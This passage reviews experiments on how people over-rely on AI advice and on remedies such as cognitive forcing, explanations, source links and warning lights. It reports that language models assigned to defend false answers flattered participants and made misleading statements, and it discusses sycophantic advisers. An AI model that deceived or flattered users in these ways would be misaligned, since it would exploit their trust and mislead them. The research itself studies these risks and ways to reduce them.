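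In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was one the participant had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The assistant disagreed with that answer, so it was always wrong on this question, even if it had been right on the previous four. Half the participants learned the correct answer after each question. Some had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint that gave its answer without reasons.

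| How often people gave up their right answer | After four right answers from the assistant | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people relied much more on the assistant that had been right. Without it, the assistant's record made no measurable difference, as the gap between 48% for the unhelpful assistant and 38% for the helpful one could be due to chance. The pattern was the same in the first two experiments on questions people were unsure about. With feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded 95% of people and the unhelpful one 61%, compared with 90% and 89% without feedback.

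The 67% who switched had learned from the feedback, but they all gave up a right answer for a wrong one, because the experiment was designed so that the assistant was wrong on the question that counted. They had good reason to defer. They had seen the assistant get four out of four questions right, and two of their own confident answers had been wrong. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

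The people who followed the unhelpful assistant are harder to defend. When there are only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer. After only four errors, people might reasonably expect the fifth answer to be better, but participants in the first experiment rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 and still followed it 61% of the time. As Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance would predict, when participants had no better answer, they used the assistant's despite their low opinion of it.

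People without feedback noticed some of the errors. On the first four questions of the third experiment's conversations, they accepted the assistant's argument 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Yet those who had heard four arguments for wrong answers were no more sceptical on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

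### Does trust grow or only shrink?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their fourth experiment, everyone received feedback on the answers. On the first question, before the model had any record, people accepted its answer 83% of the time when it disagreed with theirs, which left little room for an increase. After the model had answered four questions correctly, they accepted its fifth answer 90% of the time, but the rise was not statistically significant.

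The third experiment suggests that trust can also grow. Feedback about a helpful assistant seems to have raised its success on the last question from 38% to 67%. These participants were very sure of their own answers, so they relied on the assistant less at first and a good record could make more difference. When people know little about the subject, trust may appear only to shrink because they begin by accepting nearly everything.

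People's knowledge also affected whether they could resist a false argument. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which people could not tell from the assistant's record whether it was right this time. Among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, the assistant was about as persuasive when arguing for a falsehood as for the truth. Among those who were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth. People mostly consult an assistant about things they are unsure of, where this protection is weakest. Participants who described themselves as more expert in a subject were not better at resisting persuasion, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were.

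When the model flattered someone in its first message, the odds that the person eventually accepted its answer were about two and a half times as high. The researchers controlled for whether the person had opened by disagreeing, but they did not assign flattery at random, so the model may have flattered people who were already easier to persuade.

### Conversation, hints and human advisers

Conversation made wrong answers more persuasive. Averaged over all conditions in the third experiment, 42% of people who talked to the assistant gave up their right answer, compared with 17% of those who saw a one-line hint. Older experiments with bare recommendations may therefore understate how often people will follow a chatbot, at least when it argues for its answer.

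By the researchers' main measure, the assistant's record had about as strong an effect with hints as with conversations. People may have learned whether the source was usually right or wrong, as they would with a warning light, without forming anything like a personal relationship with it.

In the fourth experiment, some advisers were other participants. Across all five questions, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was a language model (GPT-5) and 65% of the time when it was a person. These figures include questions on which the adviser agreed with them from the start. On the last question, having a perfect record rather than two right out of four made a large difference for the model (90% against 55%) but little for human advisers (51% against 45%).

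The human advisers had no special knowledge of the questions, so the study does not compare AI with expert advice. About half the time, they had to argue against their own answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Some gave bad arguments for right answers, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". An adviser who is right for a bad reason has not earned much trust, which may be why a good record did so little to increase trust in them. A fairer test would use advisers who knew the subject.

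### What ordinary errors would look like

Because the assistants were assigned positions to defend, these experiments test how well people cope with a determined opponent. A real assistant usually makes mistakes unintentionally, and may express doubt or give way when the user objects. Jones's model sometimes gave way despite its instructions. On the sourdough question, GPT-4.5 abandoned the false answer in 54% of the conversations where it was supposed to defend it. Some companies may have reasons to steer users, though, and participants who realised that the assistant was often wrong could not tell whether it was mistaken or instructed to mislead them.

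Participants also earned nothing for accuracy, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. The percentages therefore measure how persuadable people are under these conditions, not how often assistants mislead them in daily life.

The finding that people need feedback is more likely to carry over, because daily life provides little of it. Someone who takes an assistant's advice on diet or a career may wait years for a result that has many other possible causes. Questions about history or a quarrel with a friend may never get a definite answer.

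Without feedback, people may judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people did this. In their own experiment, Jones and colleagues prevented it by having the assistant agree equally often whether it was helpful or not. Agreement can be good evidence when the adviser works independently. Suppose a user is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and an independent adviser is right on 90%. They will agree on 74% of questions, and when they agree they will be right about 97% of the time. If the adviser simply repeats the user's view, they will always agree but be right only 80% of the time. A user who can't tell these advisers apart will trust the sycophantic one more, because it agrees more often.

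### Why a good record may not predict the next answer

Even people who see every error may learn little about when the next one will come, partly because AI systems can fail on easy tasks and succeed on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues used the diagram tool to test how people react to failures on easy tasks compared with hard ones. For some participants, the tool failed on the simplest of the ten diagrams, and for others on the most complex. They expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because such failures are surprising and make the tool seem unpredictable.

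They found no clear sign of this. People bid an average of 23 cents to use the tool after seeing it fail on simple diagrams and 25 cents after seeing it fail on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Failures on simple diagrams did significantly lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them, so the failures affected opinions more clearly than behaviour. In a further analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. These people may have had weaker expectations to begin with.

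The number of errors had only a small effect on the bids. If the tool kept working at the rate people had seen, a chance to win 50 cents with it would be worth 45 cents on average after one error in ten tries, and 25 cents after five. The average bids were 27 and 21 cents, so they fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. People may have had other doubts, since they now had to write the tool's instructions themselves, but the bids suggest that they undervalued the better tool more than the worse one.

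An average bid also can't show whether people learned what to use the tool for, which is the most useful lesson. Someone who sees it fail on all the complex diagrams should keep using it for the simple ones. Anthis and colleagues point out that a tool does not have to resemble a person to be predictable. People easily know when to rely on a calculator, even though it is far better than they are at arithmetic and can't do anything else.

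An assistant's limits are harder to learn because they are not visible and it accepts any question. Suppose someone asks it 200 questions, spread evenly over ten subjects, and checks one answer in ten, or two per subject. If the assistant is wrong 30% of the time in one subject, both checked answers still have a 49% chance of being right. The user would know roughly how accurate it is overall but have almost no idea where it is weak. A long run of good answers may then make them check less, as constant reliability did in Parasuraman's monitoring experiments.

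Even a subject may be too broad a category for judging when to trust a chatbot. The chatbots in Bean's study could identify a condition from a full description but miss it when given a partial one, so a good answer to one medical question is weak evidence that the next answer will be good if the user gives less detail.

The assistant may also change. Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for their last experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. On the same questions, GPT-5 used flattery in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. When it had to defend a false answer, it made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. A person who had learned to treat flattery from GPT-4.5 as a warning sign would have seen it much less often in GPT-5.

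## What reduces overreliance and what it costs

An assistant's record is a poor guide to its next answer, so designers have tried to help people decide whether to accept each answer. They can make people think before seeing the advice, change what the advice contains, or put a warning beside it. All of these can make people less likely to accept wrong advice, but they can also make people reject right advice, and most take time.

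### Thinking before the advice appears

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think for themselves before they act on its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 online participants. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs.

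Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and its reasons at once. There were also three cognitive forcing designs. One made people answer before seeing the suggestion and then decide whether to revise, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third made them click a button to see it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
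|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people who saw wrong advice still did much worse than people with no AI. It also seems to have made people reject correct advice slightly more often. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss nearly cancelled the gain, and overall accuracy hardly changed. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, cognitive forcing would have no net effect on accuracy with an AI that was wrong about 21% of the time, and would lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points with one that was wrong 5% of the time. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded averages.

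The three cognitive forcing designs did not differ measurably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but their evidence only partly supports this trade-off. People found the cognitive forcing designs more complex, but did not report significantly less trust in the AI or less desire to use the system. People who trusted the AI less did better when it was wrong, but that could happen with any design, because people who distrust advice reject more of it.

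The researchers also conclude that cognitive forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. On the full task, including the choice of replacement, only those people improved significantly when the AI was wrong. But the gap was small for picking the ingredient to replace, where they improved by 21 points and everyone else by 17.

The type of question people must answer before reviewing AI output also affects overreliance. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, others had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group had to do both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental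 effort, and asking both kinds of question did no better. Yet users thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a company that relied on customer preference would probably choose the less effective question.

### A chatbot that asks questions

A chatbot can also make people think by withholding its answer. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that applies behavioural science to policy, with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Some participants had no AI, while others had to message a chatbot at least once before answering each question. For one of these groups the chatbot gave direct answers, and for another it asked questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?"

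The experiment measured biases in people's own decisions, not whether they accepted false statements from an AI. In one task, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard of a better room that was free. What they had already paid should not have affected their choice, but many more people kept the hotel room if they had paid in full than if they had paid a small deposit. In another, people should have kept using the more reliable route to an airport even after being late once. In a third, a clearly inferior magazine subscription, the "decoy", made an expensive one look better. The table gives the size of each bias in percentage points, so lower numbers are better.

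| | No AI | Direct chatbot | Reflective chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of money already paid | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Effect of one bad journey | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Effect of the decoy | 10 | 30 | 17 |
| Median time for the survey | 5 min 59 s | 9 min 49 s | 9 min 48 s |
| Finished the survey attentively | 94% | 70% | 65% |

The direct chatbot reduced the first two biases but worsened the third, because it identified the decoy but still recommended the expensive subscription. None of the reflective chatbot's effects on these biases was statistically significant. People who used it were therefore protected from most of the bad advice about subscriptions, but also lost most of the benefit of the good advice about rooms and routes. It made people more consistent in their answers to two versions of a moral dilemma, although the versions differ in ways that could justify different answers.

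More than a third of the people assigned to the reflective chatbot dropped out or stopped paying attention. Those who left differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that under the worst assumptions some of its results could shrink or reverse. The dropout rate is also a useful result, because people who find a tool tedious can stop using it in real life too.

When the researchers took the chatbots away and gave everyone two similar problems, the groups did not differ measurably. A few minutes with a reflective chatbot had not taught people to avoid these biases on their own.

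### When explanations help

An explanation might help people notice that an AI's advice is wrong, or just make the advice more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on beer reviews, book reviews and law-school admission questions, using cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In the review tasks, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative. They earned more for correct answers and learned after each answer whether they had been right.

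On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's verdict and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the words behind the verdict highlighted scored 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, compared with showing only the verdict and confidence. For beer reviews and law questions, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

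The exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's verdict made participants more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious errors taught participants to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also coded a sample of participants' comments on how they had used the AI. Participants described using the highlighted words to read faster in 29 comments, but described using an explanation to check the AI's reasoning in only 17.

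Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes, particularly when the explanations were easy to check. The results are compatible if the effect depends on how much work an explanation saves. Checking whether a suggested route crosses a wall takes much less time than solving a large maze. But to tell whether highlighted words represent a review fairly, a person has to read the rest of it, which was the original task.

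The rule for when to check leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier example, an error wasted 100 minutes and a check fixed 80% of errors. If the assistant is right 97% of the time, a check saves 2.4 minutes on average, so a 4-minute check isn't worthwhile. It would be if an explanation cut the checking time to one minute.

Explanations like this do not have to annoy people. In the maze experiments, participants gave up some of their earnings to use an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

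### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write an explanation for any answer, in whatever form the user requests. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats, with the model's mistakes left in.

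| | Diagnosis with little or no explanation | List of five possible diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's main diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 31% | 80% | 30% |
| Accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points (not significant) | +2.5 points (not significant) | +12.2 points |
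| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |

Radiologists who saw a list of diagnoses followed far more wrong advice, although such lists are common in medicine because they encourage doctors to consider alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so that doctors stop thinking of conditions not on it.

The researchers credit step-by-step reasoning with helping radiologists detect the model's errors. That is plausible in comparison with the list, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the plain diagnosis, which came with hardly any explanation. Part of step-by-step reasoning's advantage over the plain diagnosis may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason in steps. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit when the researchers kept only the cases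 on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. However, that comparison left out the cases where the format mattered most, and step-by-step reasoning still did better in another analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was right.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found that well-written explanations of forecasts of household electricity use did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks and made it harder to spot forecasts based on abnormal data. Language models stood in for the readers in all of these experiments, so the findings don't show how people respond to such explanations, though they are a reason to test them on people.

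### Adding sources

Assistants usually explain their answers without being asked, and many now add links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both features in an experiment with 308 people. They chose yes-or-no and two-option questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot study. Each participant saw eight answers from a fictional assistant, four right and four wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. The last two rows of the table were calculated from the results.

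| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Average time per question | 58 s | 64 s | 79 s | 82 s |
| Accuracy with half the answers right | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Accuracy if 90% of the answers were right | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

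Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones.

When half the answers were wrong, people did better with sources alone than with explanations alone, but this doesn't mean that an assistant should give sources instead of explanations. If the assistant were right 90% of the time and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, explanations alone would do better than sources alone, because there would be many more right answers to accept. Giving both would be best.

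The most realistic comparison is between explanations with and without links. Adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%, while agreement with right answers changed little. People took about 18 seconds longer per question.

Of the 308 participants, 189 opened none of the links. People answered correctly 60% of the time when they opened a source and 49% of the time when they had sources but did not open any. They chose whether to open sources, so some of this gap may reflect differences in how careful people were.

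These links were also better than many that people encounter in practice. They led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate even when the assistant's answer was wrong, so a reader could notice that the two disagreed. Links can't help in this way if the assistant has repeated a false claim from the linked page.

Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves, which gave people a way to spot the error. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted them, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons.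 Kim and colleagues propose that products highlight contradictions, which could help because most people accepted these answers even though the contradiction was visible.

People rated answers more highly when they came with explanations or sources, even when the answers were wrong. They were also much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. After a wrong answer, 65% wanted to ask one when they saw only the answer, compared with 28% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations can therefore discourage people from asking questions that would expose an error.

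### Alerts about biased rankings

A warning can come from outside the system that gives the advice. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the earlier experiment on search rankings and votes with 3,600 people, most of them American. The new experiment used real web pages about the 2015 contest between David Cameron and Ed Miliband for British prime minister. Two-thirds of the participants saw a ranking that put all the pages favouring one candidate above all those favouring the other.

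The number of people supporting the candidate whom the ranking favoured rose by 39.0% with no alert, by 22.1% with a banner naming that candidate as the favoured one, and by 13.8% when a label beside each result also showed which candidate it favoured. If 50 people in 100 had supported the candidate beforehand, about 70 would have done so afterwards with no alert, 61 with the banner, and 57 with the banner and labels.

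The labels probably worked partly by changing what people read. They showed that the other candidate's pages began at the sixteenth result, and people who saw the labels clicked more often on pages from that point down and spent more time on them. This fits the view that biased rankings influence people mainly through exposure.

Noticing the bias did not protect people by itself. Among those who saw no alert, the few who mentioned bias afterwards had moved further towards the favoured candidate than everyone else. They may have noticed the bias only because they had read more of the biased pages.

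These alerts were as accurate as the researchers could make them, because independent raters had already scored every page for bias. A browser extension would have to judge pages automatically, and would sometimes warn people about a fair ranking. The experiment didn't test the effect of such false alarms. More people also moved away from the favoured candidate when they saw the labels than when they saw no alert, so some may have been reacting against the ranking instead of ignoring it. Alternating pages for and against each candidate eliminated the effect and required no effort from the reader, but it makes sense only where both sides deserve equal space.

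### A traffic light for doctors

In a randomised trial with 72 doctors, all trained in using language models, Qazi and colleagues tested a warning tied to individual answers. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could choose whether to look at a recommendation that ChatGPT-5.1 had produced in advance. Three recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The trial registration describes a single supervised session of about 75 minutes, with the cases in random order.

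Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a nudge with two parts. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard sets of medical questions, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation had a confidence rating and a coloured light. The rating was the average of three models' estimates (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) of how likely the recommendation was to be right. The light was red if the rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

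Reviewers graded the answers much as in Qazi's earlier trial. Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points on each.

The trial is good evidence that the nudge helped these doctors, but the size of the benefit is uncertain and so is the reason for it:

- *Right and wrong advice.* The result averages over all six cases. Doctors may have rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or done both. They may even have lost something on the sound cases and gained more on the others.
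- *Two cues at once.* The same doctors saw the overall accuracy figure and the coloured lights, so the trial can't show how much either contributed.
- *Planted errors.* ChatGPT did not make these mistakes by itself, so other models may have found them easy to spot. Models can share blind spots, and one of the three raters was the model that had written the advice. The lights may therefore be less accurate for natural errors.
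- *Frequent errors.* Half of the recommendations were flawed, so a red light was likely to be justified.

Frequent errors could have a large effect. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of flawed recommendations and 10% of sound ones. If half of all recommendations are flawed, eight in nine red lights are correct, but if one in 20 is flawed, only about three in ten are. Doctors might then start to ignore the red lights, as operators do when many alarms are false.

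People can also rely too much on the lights, which are themselves an automated aid. A doctor who checks only red cases will miss every error that gets an orange or green light. This would be an omission error like those of the pilots who missed failures that triggered no alert. The nudge also requires three extra model judgements for each answer. The registered outcomes measure the quality of diagnosis, not whether the lights slowed the doctors down or annoyed them.

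### General warnings and training

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and the red light has the accuracy assumed above. The light will mark 135 answers, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones. If a general notice prompts someone to check 135 answers at random, those will include only about 7 wrong ones. The light is therefore a much better guide to what to check, even with many false alarms, as long as people respond to it by checking the answer rather than rejecting it.

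In most experiments, specific cues have more effect than generic warnings. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of online searches about vaccination in which generic warnings about misleading information had little or no effect on what people knew or believed unless they came with clear facts. In their own experiment, labels on individual results had more effect than the banner alone. In the car comparisons, colour highlighting led people to ask more questions, mainly about the figures that needed checking.

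General caution can still help when errors are common, as it seems to have done in the experiment on first-person hedges. If nearly all the answers had been right, the same caution would mostly have slowed participants down.

There is less evidence on training. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about biases beforehand. We can't tell from Qazi's earlier trial what training achieved, because every doctor in it had been trained. The newer trial suggests that adding a nudge to training helps, but not that a nudge could replace training. Doctors also need medical knowledge to respond usefully to a red light.

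None of these experiments compared a general warning, a training course and a specific cue on the same task. The case for specific cues is therefore good but indirect, and it depends on the cue being accurate. Payments for accuracy and feedback on each answer have also helped people reject wrong advice while accepting right advice. However, a product can rarely offer such feedback because it would need to know the right answer.

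| Remedy | Effect on reliance | Cost | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | Following wrong advice fell from 64% to 48%; accepting right advice fell by about 5 points | Waiting or answering first; a more complex system | No gain in overall accuracy |
| Reflective chatbot (BIT) | Less influence from both good and bad advice | About 4 extra minutes on a 6-minute survey; many people dropped out | Dropouts may have distorted the results |
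| Explanations that are hard to check (Bansal and colleagues) | More acceptance of right and wrong advice on two of three tasks | More to read | The effect differed for book reviews |
| Explanations that are easy to check (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Less acceptance of wrong advice on hard tasks | Little; people gave up money to have them | Few real questions are as easy to check as a maze |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Spitzer and colleagues) | Much less acceptance of wrong advice than with a list of diagnoses, but about the same as with little explanation | Three times as much text as a plain diagnosis | The advice itself was also better |
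| Links added to explanations (Kim and colleagues) | Agreement with wrong answers fell from 83% to 77%; little change for right ones | About 18 seconds per question | The linked pages were unusually reliable |
| Alerts about biased rankings (Epstein and colleagues) | Growth in support for the favoured candidate fell from 39% to 22%, or 14% with labels | Someone has to rate every page | Nobody tested false alarms |
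| Accuracy figure and traffic light (Qazi and colleagues) | Diagnostic reasoning rose by 7.6 points; effects on right and wrong advice not separated | Three extra model judgements per answer | Planted errors in half the cases |
| Colour highlighting of doubtful figures | More people corrected a wrong figure | Extra queries | The highlighting was unusually accurate |
| First-person hedges | Less agreement with the AI overall | People were less willing to use it | Half the answers were wrong |
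| Payments and feedback | More rejection of wrong advice, with no loss of right advice | Money, and a known right answer | The experiment did not separate the two |
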